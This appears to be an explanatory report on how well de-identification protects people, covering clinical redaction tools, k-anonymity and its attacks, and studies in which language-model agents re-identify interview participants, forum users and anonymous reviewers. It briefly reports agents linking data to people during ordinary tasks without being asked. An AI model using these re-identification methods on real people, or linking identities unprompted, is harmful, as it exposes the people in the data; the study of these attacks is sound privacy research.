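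Further training reduced some of the gaps. Training NeuroNER on clinical notes filled with varied names raised its recall from 95.3% to 97.8% and cut its average deviation by ethnicity from 4.4 points to 1.9. Training it on the same kind of notes filled only with popular names lowered recall to 86.5% and widened the gaps by both ethnicity and popularity. The varied training names came from the same 16 sets as the test names, although no name appeared in both, so the improvement might be smaller for names from other sets.

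The tools in this test date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones may have smaller gaps, but the more recent evaluations described here don't settle whether they do. Palacios and colleagues report no results by patient group, because that would have required extracting the details they were trying to remove. In the Morpheus test, all but one of the 500 fictional patients had a name in Greek script. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and that names under-represented in its training data are at greater risk. However, the model card gives recall by language and not by the ethnic origin of names.

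### Moving a tool to another hospital

A trained model can perform poorly on notes unlike those it was trained on. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, ran six de-identification systems on six collections of notes. In a set of nursing notes, one trained model found 39% of the names, while dictionary tools found 97%. Burkin (2026) cites these figures in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*.

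The trained model was a version of RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, with further training on a 2014 benchmark of medical records. PyDeID and PhysioNet-DeID rely on dictionaries and hand-written rules. These are the shares of names that each one found:

| Test notes | RoBERTa | PyDeID | PhysioNet-DeID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 benchmark | 72% | 94% | 81% |
| Nursing notes, Boston | 39% | 97% | 97% |
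| Pathology reports, Australia | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| Radiology reports, Toronto | 14% | 57% | 50% |
| Radiology reports, Hamilton, Ontario | 63% | 93% | 68% |

The famous comparison favors the two dictionary tools, because their developers built both on notes from the same Boston hospital. On the Toronto reports, where none of the three tools had that advantage, the dictionary tools missed about half the names but still found far more than RoBERTa. Moore and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned where names usually appear. In the 2014 benchmark, most names are at the top of the record, near other identifiers such as the record number, while in the Boston and Toronto notes they are scattered through the text.

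An overall score would have hidden this failure. On the Toronto reports, RoBERTa and PhysioNet-DeID had nearly the same F1 across all identifiers (0.789 and 0.798), although one found 14% of the names and the other 50%. Two-thirds of the identifying words in those reports were dates.

Removing everything that either RoBERTa or PyDeID flagged raised recall across all identifiers to 98.3% on the Boston notes. But precision works out to about 18%, so roughly four in five removals were unnecessary.

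A tool's performance can also change within one hospital. TiDE caught 75.9% of identifiers in the Houston cancer notes and 97.6% in 49 neurology notes from the same institution, both times without its list of known patient details. The neurology set was put together with TiDE in mind and contained mostly standard identifiers, with few of the local ones that had caused trouble in the cancer notes. A hospital that had tested only the neurology notes would have had little warning of the lower rate in the cancer notes.

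### Privacy Filter beyond its benchmark

OpenAI ran its own stress tests on Privacy Filter. In one, the researchers wrote short English examples in which a clue to the meaning of a detail, such as "my home landline number", came before it, after it or not at all. The filter's recall depended heavily on the clue:

| Kind of detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
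| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Telephone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Password or access key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All kinds | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The last column is a severe test, because a bare number is hard for a person to classify too. But the filter missed more than half of the addresses even when the words just before them indicated that an address would follow. In similar tests with the clue first, recall was 95.6% in English and 71.5% to 82.1% in eleven other languages.

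Besides warning about compliance, OpenAI says in the model card that the filter does not replace a policy review or a legal determination, and recommends that medical, legal and financial users keep people in the review process.

Burkin tested the filter on medical text at its default settings, as one of several comparisons for a new de-identification toolkit. The filter's recall was 70.2% on synthetic clinical queries, 32.9% on the Boston nursing notes and 28.8% on discharge summaries with invented identifiers. A de-identification model from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania found 96.1% of the identifiers in the same nursing notes.

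Differing definitions explain part of the shortfall, as they did in OpenAI's own test on legal and medical texts. Burkin scored the tools against HIPAA's list, which includes dates of care. Privacy Filter is meant to mask only dates that identify a private person, and it has no category for hospitals. On the discharge summaries, 96.4% of what it removed was a real identifier, so someone who checked only the removals would have found few errors. But a hospital relying on Safe Harbor would still have had more than 20,000 of the 29,023 identifiers in its notes.

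## How a dataset can satisfy k-anonymity and still expose people

A tool could remove every name, address and record number from a hospital's files, and the remaining details might still identify a patient. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, released records on about 135,000 patients. It had removed names and addresses but left in each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Governor William Weld lived. The list gave the same three details beside each voter's name. In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those men in his ZIP code, so the three details were enough to identify his medical records.

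Weld was not unusual. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and ZIP code probably single out 87% of Americans. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, recalculated the share as 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't fully explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that coarse age data in the 1990 census had contributed. A rough calculation in American Scientist (2014) also gives 87%. If every ZIP code had 5,000 men, with birth dates spread evenly over a century, about 4,360 of them would have a birth date that no other man there shared. In reality, people are concentrated in the more populous ZIP codes and larger age groups, where they are harder to single out.

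Golle's figures for 2000 also show how quickly uniqueness falls when a publisher gives less detail:

| Published along with sex | Unique by ZIP code | Unique by county |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |

### A table that passes the test

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati turned this idea into a test in 1998. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. To make a dataset pass, a publisher makes details less precise, for example by changing an age of 34 to "30–39", or deletes records that still stand out. An attacker who knows someone's age and ZIP code can then narrow the search to no fewer than k records. Many publishers choose a k of 5.

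This invented hospital release has a k of 3, with age and ZIP code as the quasi-identifiers:

| Age | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 0213* | HIV |
| 30–39 | 0213* | HIV |
| 30–39 | 0213* | HIV |
| 40–49 | 0213* | Diabetes |
| 40–49 | 0213* | Ovarian cancer |
| 40–49 | 0213* | Depression |
| 50–59 | 0213* | Asthma |
| 50–59 | 0213* | Hepatitis C |
| 50–59 | 0213* | Migraine |

Anna is 34, and her neighbour knows that she is a patient at this hospital. Three records fit her, and all three list HIV. In this homogeneity attack, the neighbour can't tell which record is Anna's but learns her diagnosis anyway.

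The records that could belong to Ben, who is 45, contain three different diagnoses. His colleague knows that he is a man, which rules out ovarian cancer, and that he doesn't have diabetes, so the colleague can infer that he has depression. Researchers call this a background knowledge attack.

Carla, who is 52, is also a patient at a second hospital, which publishes its own 3-anonymous table. The records in that table that could be hers show hepatitis C, epilepsy and gout. If both hospitals recorded the same condition, it must be hepatitis C, the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) describes attacks of this kind, in which two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish anonymised data. A hospital can't easily prevent them, because it would need to track what every other organisation publishes about its patients.

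The table is still 3-anonymous, because the definition restricts only the quasi-identifiers. A publisher can meet it whatever the diagnosis column contains.

### What l-diversity and t-closeness repair

A stricter test, l-diversity, in its simplest form also requires every group to contain at least l different diagnoses. The hospital would have to merge Anna's group with another, so her neighbour could no longer be sure of her diagnosis. An attacker with background knowledge would have to rule out at least l − 1 diagnoses to identify someone's. But Ben's group already contained three diagnoses, and his colleague could still identify his by ruling out the other two.

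Counting diagnoses also ignores how common and how similar they are. Suppose 1% of all patients in a release have HIV, but in one group half have HIV and the other half have flu. The group has two diagnoses, so it passes with an l of 2, yet anyone who can place a person in that group can put their chance of having HIV at 50% instead of 1%. A group whose diagnoses are gastritis, stomach ulcer and stomach cancer would pass with an l of 3 but still reveal that everyone in it has a stomach disease.

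T-closeness limits such shifts by requiring the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a set distance, t, of the mix in the whole release. A small t would rule out the HIV group, and it would also rule out the stomach group if the distance measure treated related diagnoses as similar. Because t-closeness makes the groups more alike, researchers learn less about how disease varies with age or place.

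Neither test would reliably have protected Carla, since both apply to one release at a time. Both also depend on the publisher knowing which columns an attacker could look up elsewhere. A cautious publisher might therefore treat every column as a quasi-identifier, including diagnosis. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that even this can fail.

### Reading the blanks

If every column is a quasi-identifier, l-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity, so one attack can defeat all three. Cohen's attack, called downcoding, recovers more precise values from the coarse ones in a release. It works because publishers, to keep the data useful, avoid making any value coarser than the test requires.

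Suppose a 2-anonymous release contains two people with the same entries, "over 65: yes" and "high income: *", where the asterisk marks a hidden value. If both or neither had high incomes, the publisher could have shown the value and still satisfied 2-anonymity. The asterisk therefore means that exactly one of them has a high income.

In Cohen's main example, a group contains k − 1 ordinary records and one outlier. The publisher has to coarsen a column only where the outlier's value is unusual, so an attacker can tell from the coarsened columns where the outlier differs from everyone else. With many columns, these differences can describe a particular person.

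Cohen proved that for any k, there are datasets on which every k-anonymity method that uses fixed categories (such as city, state and country) and coarsens no more than necessary is vulnerable. In one theorem, the attacker recovers more precise values than those released in at least three-eighths of the columns for a constant fraction of the records, with probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows. Another theorem covers every column of every record, but for more contrived data.

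These proofs refute the claim that k-anonymity always protects people if every column is treated as a quasi-identifier. They don't establish how many real releases are vulnerable. The attack requires data with many columns and a suitable structure, and Cohen assumes the attacker knows how the data are distributed. He did not test the attack on de-identification software, and as far as he knew, none of the free packages he listed guarantees that it coarsens data as little as possible.

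### The edX students

Cohen also attacked a real dataset, the records of 476,532 students who took online courses through edX. Harvard and MIT had processed the records to be 5-anonymous before publishing them. The universities' team checked 17 combinations of details separately. Sixteen each covered one course, along with the student's sex, birth year, country, enrolment and number of forum posts, and the last was the list of courses the student took. The team did not check what someone could do with several combinations at once.

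The table shows how many students were unique to different attackers. Many students left out their sex, birth year or education, so the last column counts only those who were unique even if a blank could match any value.

| Attacker | Details known | Unique students | Unique despite blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with all 17 combinations | Everything listed above | 33,925 | 9,125 |
| Acquaintance | Sex, birth year, country, courses taken | 31,797 | 7,108 |
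| Employer | Sex, birth year, country, education, certificates earned | 5,542 | 732 |
| Classmate | Forum posts in each course | 120 | 120 |

The data failed even the publishers' own test, since 245 students each had a list of courses that no other student shared. This was probably because the team deleted some records after checking the course lists.

Of the 732 students exposed to an employer, 333 had failed at least one course. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to a LinkedIn recruiting service, searched for 135 students whose certificates made them easy to recognise, and found three. The dataset revealed that each had enrolled in a course and not completed it, which their LinkedIn profiles didn't mention. He was roughly 90 to 95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them because his university's ethics board had told him not to contact the students. Harvard and MIT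 replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one after he reported the problem.

Three students are 2.2% of those Cohen looked for and less than 0.001% of those in the dataset. The 2.2% figure is more useful for judging the risk to someone an attacker is looking for, although Cohen chose students who were easier than most to find.

### When any detail can identify

Some datasets can't be sensibly divided into quasi-identifiers and other columns. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed names and told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and the dates, they probably couldn't find those ratings reliably in the data.

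In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) could single out 99% of subscribers' records using eight film ratings with dates accurate to within 14 days, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Their method gives more weight to obscure films and accepts the best match only if it scores well above the second best. Few people have seen the same handful of obscure films at about the same time, so most subscribers had no close match in the data. A publisher could hardly group similar subscribers without destroying the detail that made the ratings useful.

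Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that disclosing people's ratings is a privacy problem even if most people wouldn't mind, because a viewing history can reveal some subscribers' politics or sexuality. Exposing one subscriber is enough for a privacy breach.

### Unique is not the same as identified

To name someone, an attacker needs a unique record, an outside source that contains both the person's name and the same details, and a correct match between the two. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) lists an attack from 2008, apparently the Netflix one, as re-identifying 2 of 50 people, far below 99%, with neither match verified.

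In another test, Sweeney tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their DNA data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that 579 of them had given their birth date, sex and ZIP code, and that she named 241, or 42%. When the project checked her names, 97% were correct, allowing for nicknames. By Golle's estimate, about 63% of the 579 should have had a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. She had no match for most of the people she failed to name, and a better source of names might have exposed more of them.

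Some critics also point out that most datasets cover only part of a population. If an employer finds one record that fits an employee, that record could belong to somebody else with the same details. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) uses a statistical model to calculate how likely this is. If a random person has a given combination of details with probability p, the chance that nobody else in a population of n people has it is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

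The chance that no one else shared Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code was 58%. A guess might have been right even if someone did, so the chance that Sweeney had the correct man was 77%. It would have been 99.8% if the records had also given his number of children. Rocher and colleagues tested the model on samples containing 1% of a census population. Among the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not. An attacker with such a model can therefore often tell whether a match is reliable, which weakens the critics' argument considerably.

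The same paper estimates that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people unique. The abstract applies this to Americans, but the calculation was for Massachusetts. The estimate also assumes that an attacker knows all 15 details, which is plausible for a data broker or a spouse but less so for a stranger. The figure is an upper limit on the share of people such an attacker could identify, not a count of people who have been identified.

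### The case for de-identification

Defenders of de-identification say the famous attacks were on data that no specialist would have approved. Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* makes this point about the Weld, Netflix and genome cases. Full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code allow more than 3 billion combinations, about ten for every American, which helps explain why most people's combination is unique. HIPAA's Safe Harbor bans both full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. By Golle's figures, just replacing the birth date with the birth year would have cut the share of unique people from 63.3% to 0.2%.

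El Emam and colleagues reviewed the evidence published up to October 2010 and found 14 successful attacks, which on average re-identified 26% of records, or 34% in attacks on health data. But 12 of the 14 were on data that did not meet a recognised standard. In one of the two exceptions, researchers matched a small number of UK census records to a household survey. In the other, which HHS commissioned, researchers tested about 15,000 patient records that met Safe Harbor and correctly re-identified two people, or 0.013%.

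That is strong evidence that following a standard makes a difference, but it comes from a single test. El Emam and colleagues called the evidence insufficient to say how well de-identification works. The 34% average for health data had a confidence interval from 0 to 74%, and they thought unpublished attacks could move the averages either way. They advised organisations to keep de-identifying data and to add contracts that forbid re-identification. In *Correction* (2015), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all of them did paid consulting on de-identification. Readers of the review should know this, although it doesn't change the count, since anyone can check whether a dataset contained full birth dates.

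Controlling access helps too. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that researchers have described no further methods of re-identification for data that only approved users can see and nobody can link to other sources. Sweeney's attack on Weld would have failed if she had been unable to link the two lists.

Cohen chose the edX data to answer the defenders. Harvard and MIT designed the release to comply with the federal law on student records and had lawyers and privacy experts oversee it. The experts left certificates out of the quasi-identifiers even though edX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let people display them. A defender could call this an avoidable mistake, but an outsider who learns only that a dataset is 5-anonymous can't tell whether its publishers made a similar one.

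### What 0.013% leaves out

The HHS test had only two successes, so the true rate is uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 2,100. Even if the rate is exactly 0.013%, about 1,300 people would be identified in a release of 10 million records.

Like other averages, the percentage also doesn't show whether the risk is spread evenly or falls on a few people with unusual details. Golle found that uniqueness rises steeply after age 50. Given sex, county and full birth date, 44% of Americans are in a group of five or fewer, but among those over 60 the figure is 63%. Practitioners often report averages even when they test carefully. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a simulated attack on insurance claims that picked a patient at random 10,000 times and took the average success rate as the risk. A real attacker may be after a particular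 person, such as a celebrity or an ex-husband, whose risk could be higher than that average.

A re-identification rate is based on the number of correctly matched records, so it would not include Anna, whose neighbour learned her diagnosis without finding out which record was hers. The rate also depends on what the attackers could look up. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, complains that hospitals still remove a list of identifiers chosen in the 1990s, although researchers have since matched patient records to newspaper reports of car accidents. None of the six attacks on health data in the review involved the free text of clinical notes, which can identify people in other ways.

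Publishing only totals can still expose people. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) rebuilt 97 million individual records from the census's published tables. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau switched to a method based on differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what a publisher releases. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results, P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]. Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise to their statistics. If ε is 0.1, including Anna's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The bound holds for every person in the data, however unusual, and whatever the attacker already knows.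 The ε values of repeated releases add up, so Carla's two hospitals could calculate a limit on her combined exposure. The noise makes the statistics less accurate, especially for small groups, and a large ε guarantees little, since a result could become 22,000 times more likely if ε is 10. Attackers can also still draw conclusions about a person from facts about a group. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* shows that one can guess people's race or ethnicity from the protected 2020 data by assuming that everyone belongs to the majority on their block. For 98% of respondents, such guesses are right 75% of the time on average, but they would be almost as good for someone who had never filled in the census.

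## Identifying people from text after the listed identifiers are gone

Clinical notes have no columns that a publisher could make less precise, as it can with a table. A note might mention that the patient is a retired ferry captain, has twin daughters and broke a hip at a wedding. Apart from its catch-all, HIPAA's list covers none of these details, so a redaction tool could achieve 100% recall on the listed identifiers and still leave a description that fits one person.

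### Matching redacted notes to patients

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, tested whether software could match a redacted note to its patient, using records of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They redacted the notes with a de-identification tool and paired each note with a profile of its patient, which could include birth date, sex, race, address and record number. They then trained a matching model on the pairs. One neural network turned each note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each profile. Training adjusted both networks so that a note scored higher with its own patient's profile than with anyone else's. The researchers then gave the model redacted notes from other patients and checked whether it ranked the right profile first. This method needs no human labels, so gaps in a gold standard can't affect the score.

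Of the three tools tested, ClinicalBERT protected patients best. When ClinicalBERT had masked almost nothing, the model matched about 90% of the notes to the right person among several thousand. That fell to about 40% when ClinicalBERT had masked 5% of the text. After it had masked everything it classified as an identifier, more than 20% of the text, the model still matched 9% of the notes. About half of the matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. One patient could be identified from age, sex and home city because nobody else in the database shared all three.

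The 9% is an imperfect measure of how many patients could still be identified after perfect recall. Safe Harbor requires the removal of cities, so that patient's note still contained a listed identifier, and other matches may also have depended on things ClinicalBERT missed. The test also favored the attacker, who had the hospital's patient database. All the patients had the same condition and came from one medical center, and the researchers had picked notes that repeated many of the profile details near the beginning. An outsider would probably identify far fewer patients.

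But the matching model was small, and about half of the lightly masked notes it matched wrongly still contained an address, birth date or record number that should have made the match easy. A better model might well exceed 9%. Few outsiders have a hospital's patient database, but the hospital can use its own to run the same test before it releases anything. To make fewer than 1% of these notes matchable, Weill Cornell would have had to mask more than a fifth of the text.

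### Why recall is a poor guide to this risk

Recall gives every identifier the same weight. Knowing a person's sex only halves the number of people a note could describe, while knowing their full birth date narrows it to roughly one in 30,000. A tool that always removes sex but often misses birth dates can have good recall and protect almost nobody.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore scored tools by how many people an attacker could still identify. They generated texts about 100 fictional people whose details came from US census data. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a telephone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation or marital status. Each of 12 tools processed the texts, and GPT-4.1 then tried to infer what was missing. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if it recovered enough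 other details that a guess at the person's identity had more than a one-in-five chance of being right. That threshold corresponds to a k of 5.

| Tool | Details stated in standard form | Stated in unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
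| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure, Microsoft's commercial service, did best overall but removed a lot of harmless text. When the details were in standard form, the tools caught most of the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from indirect ones. In a separate test, the texts contained nine indirect identifiers and no direct ones, and GPT-4.1 could still re-identify 60% of the people after Presidio processed the texts. When a text only implied the details, the tools made little difference. These re-identification rates are higher than they would be for ordinary people, because the researchers chose profiles whose five indirect details were almost enough on their own to identify someone.

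### Online profiles and scientist interviews

An attacker without a patient database can search the web. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language-model agents identify people this way. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% at 90% precision. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

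In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a pool of about 89,000. They set the match threshold high enough that 99% of the named matches were correct. At that precision, their method found 45.1% of the accounts, while a classical method adapted from the attack on Netflix's film ratings found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues caution that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn pages may not care about anonymity. They therefore expect recall to be lower in practice, but they expect precision to hold up because an attacker that gives no answer when unsure should not guess wrong more often about ordinary users. That is plausible, but for ethical reasons they didn't test it on forum users who were actually trying to stay anonymous. Recall also depends on how much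 someone writes. In a test on film discussions, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Researchers have also tried to identify people from text that a company had redacted before publication. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI at work, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first matches within weeks. Each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues repeated the test on the scientists. Two later papers from Li's group at Northeastern University, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), covered all 1,250 interviews.

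| Study | Interviews attempted | Matches | Share of those attempted | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who discussed published work | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Li and colleagues | All | 53 | 4.2% | 4.2% of 1,250 |
| Wen and Li | All | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 |

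The lower figures, such as 3.4%, are closer to the risk for an average participant, and the higher ones, such as 27%, are closer to the risk for a scientist who described a published project, so quoting either alone could mislead readers. The counts of 53 and 43 matches used different criteria, so the fall doesn't mean that attackers got worse. Li and colleagues also counted cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors, while Wen and Li required the same name from at least three of four runs.

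None of these matches is certain, because nobody outside Anthropic has the true identities to check them against. The agent used by Lermen and colleagues named 11 scientists, and the researchers rejected two because the transcripts contradicted those scientists' academic records. They accepted the other nine but wrote that they could not fully verify them.

When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts published and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Some of the scientists criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules.

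### Defenses, and whom they stop

Li and colleagues used their 53 identifiable interviews to test a defense called AURA. It looks for clues that could lead to a particular person, whether or not they are listed identifiers, and rewrites only those passages. The researchers then tested whether three language models could identify the interviewees. Depending on the model, they were identified in 26 to 40 of the interviews after Presidio had masked them, 10 to 12 after an earlier rewriting method, and 0 to 7 after the main versions of AURA. This is a large improvement, although even 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true identification rate of about 6%. The main versions of AURA kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers had marked as useful for analysis.

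Rewriting methods can also look better than they are if the developer knows what the test will measure. Krčo and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly rewrites a text until a simulated attacker can no longer infer the details on a given list. When the method used the exact list of details in the benchmark, the attacker re-identified 2% of people from texts in standard form. When it used the general-purpose list that comes with Presidio, the attacker re-identified 56%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2% figure to a hospital whose own rate would be closer to 56%.

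*The Text Beside the Image* is more optimistic about clinical text. Its author and his colleagues ran fifteen detectors on the same documents and concluded that, with a large enough combination of them, replacing identifiers with fakes has become "very safe". They measured re-identification as well as detection, so their conclusion is stronger than one based on recall alone, but it applies only to the attacks they tried.

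Wen and Li's main experiment shows how much that matters. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. To compare defenses, they used 143 interviews whose subjects had been identified by at least one of their attacking models. The table gives the share of these subjects that two OpenAI models identified, and the average for all 12 model set-ups.

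| Defense | GPT-4.1 Mini, with web search | GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 95.1% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar details | 26.6% | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Masking plus paraphrase | 18.9% | 65.0% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a model trained on past attacks flags as risky | 11.2% | 50.3% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 15.4% | 46.2% | 34.2% |
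| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 38.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |

The privacy instruction was the best defense against Terra and the worst against GPT-4.1 Mini. It offers no protection against someone who runs a downloaded model without it. A 0% score can also mislead, because a model may find the right person and withhold the name. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 0% with the instruction, but the right person's name had appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews.

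False details corrupt the data for researchers, and they may lead an attacker to accuse someone who has nothing to do with the interview.

### A score is relative to an attacker

Morris and colleagues compare de-identification to encryption, whose strength always depends on what attackers can compute. The strength of de-identification also depends on what attackers know. Charpentier and Lison had a small language model guess the details that annotators had masked in 127 European court judgments. With the best set-up, the model restored 15.3% of these details exactly when it could consult background material such as court summaries and legal reports, and 57.2% when it could also consult the original judgments.

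They also tested a version of the model that reasons before answering. It raised the score by less than one point when the model had general background material and by 8.5 points when it had the originals. So in this experiment, the attacker's knowledge mattered far more than its reasoning. An attacker could realistically have the originals of these judgments, because they are public. For hospital notes, the attacker would need access to the original records. Neither percentage is a re-identification rate, because guessing a masked date or place is not the same as naming a person.

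Attackers may also want to learn whether a patient's note was used to train a model, which a re-identification rate doesn't measure. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, trained a model to assign diagnosis codes using 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries. They then tested whether an attacker who already had a patient's note could tell if it was in the training set. Given one note from the training set and one from outside it, the attacker would rank the training note higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This attack doesn't reveal anyone's name, but it could do harm if being in the dataset is itself sensitive.

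A claim that "9% of notes can be matched" is therefore incomplete without details of who tried to match them, what information they had and what their purpose was. A claim that an AI model refuses 95% of harmful requests is incomplete in the same way, because the figure may not hold for someone who has studied the model's safeguards.

### Better attackers, same text

Once an organization has released a text, other people can keep copies indefinitely and analyze them again with better tools. In Wen and Li's experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the masked interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79.0% of the same interviews. A publisher who had tested them with the first model could have said that masking protected almost three-quarters of the participants, but it protected only about a fifth against the second.

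Not all of that difference is due to the passage of time. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small, cheap model when it came out, and stronger ones might have done better even then. The interviews describe people with a public presence online, so the percentages don't apply to the general population. Kimi K3 identified 85.3%, even more than Terra. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so an AI company can't withdraw that ability by changing its own service.

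People can be identified from older data too. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the Netflix ratings from 2006. In the version of the test with the least information, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. The researchers also found that agents sometimes link data to a person during ordinary tasks without being asked.

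*Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, without web access, identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and a redaction tool would probably have found little in them to remove. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news article on the study, gives success rates on the same reviews ranging from 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 55.4% for Fable. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing the model had seen in training, so a professor with many publications is much more exposed than a typical patient.

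According to Lermen and colleagues, the models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but they do in minutes what could take a person hours. Many people were safe mainly because nobody would have spent those hours on them. New information can also expose people, even if the models don't improve. In one interview Li describes, the agent couldn't find the main project discussed, apparently because the paper was still under review. Once the paper is published, the same transcript may be enough to identify the scientist.

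Scores for AI safeguards also become outdated, because people find new ways around a filter after the developer has tested it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least replace the filter, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But an organization can't recall hospital notes or a model once other people have copies, so before releasing either, it has to allow for better attackers than those in its test.

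## How rare targets change what an error rate means

Most of the people a company's safety filter screens want help with something harmless, such as homework or a spreadsheet. When harmful requests are a tiny share of the traffic, a filter can do well in a test and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks something. The share of requests that are harmful is called the base rate, and neither recall nor the false alarm rate reflects it.

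### Ten million requests

Suppose an AI service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 950 | 99,990 | 100,940 |
| Filter lets through | 50 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

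The filter stops all but 50 of the harmful requests. But of the roughly 101,000 requests it blocks, only 950 are harmful, so its precision is 0.94%. Bayes' rule gives the precision from the base rate b, the recall r and the false alarm rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Perfect recall would barely help here, because only 1,000 of about 101,000 blocks would be correct, still less than 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The table keeps recall at 95%, except in the last row.

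| False alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 0.94% | 99.00% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 49% | 99.99% |
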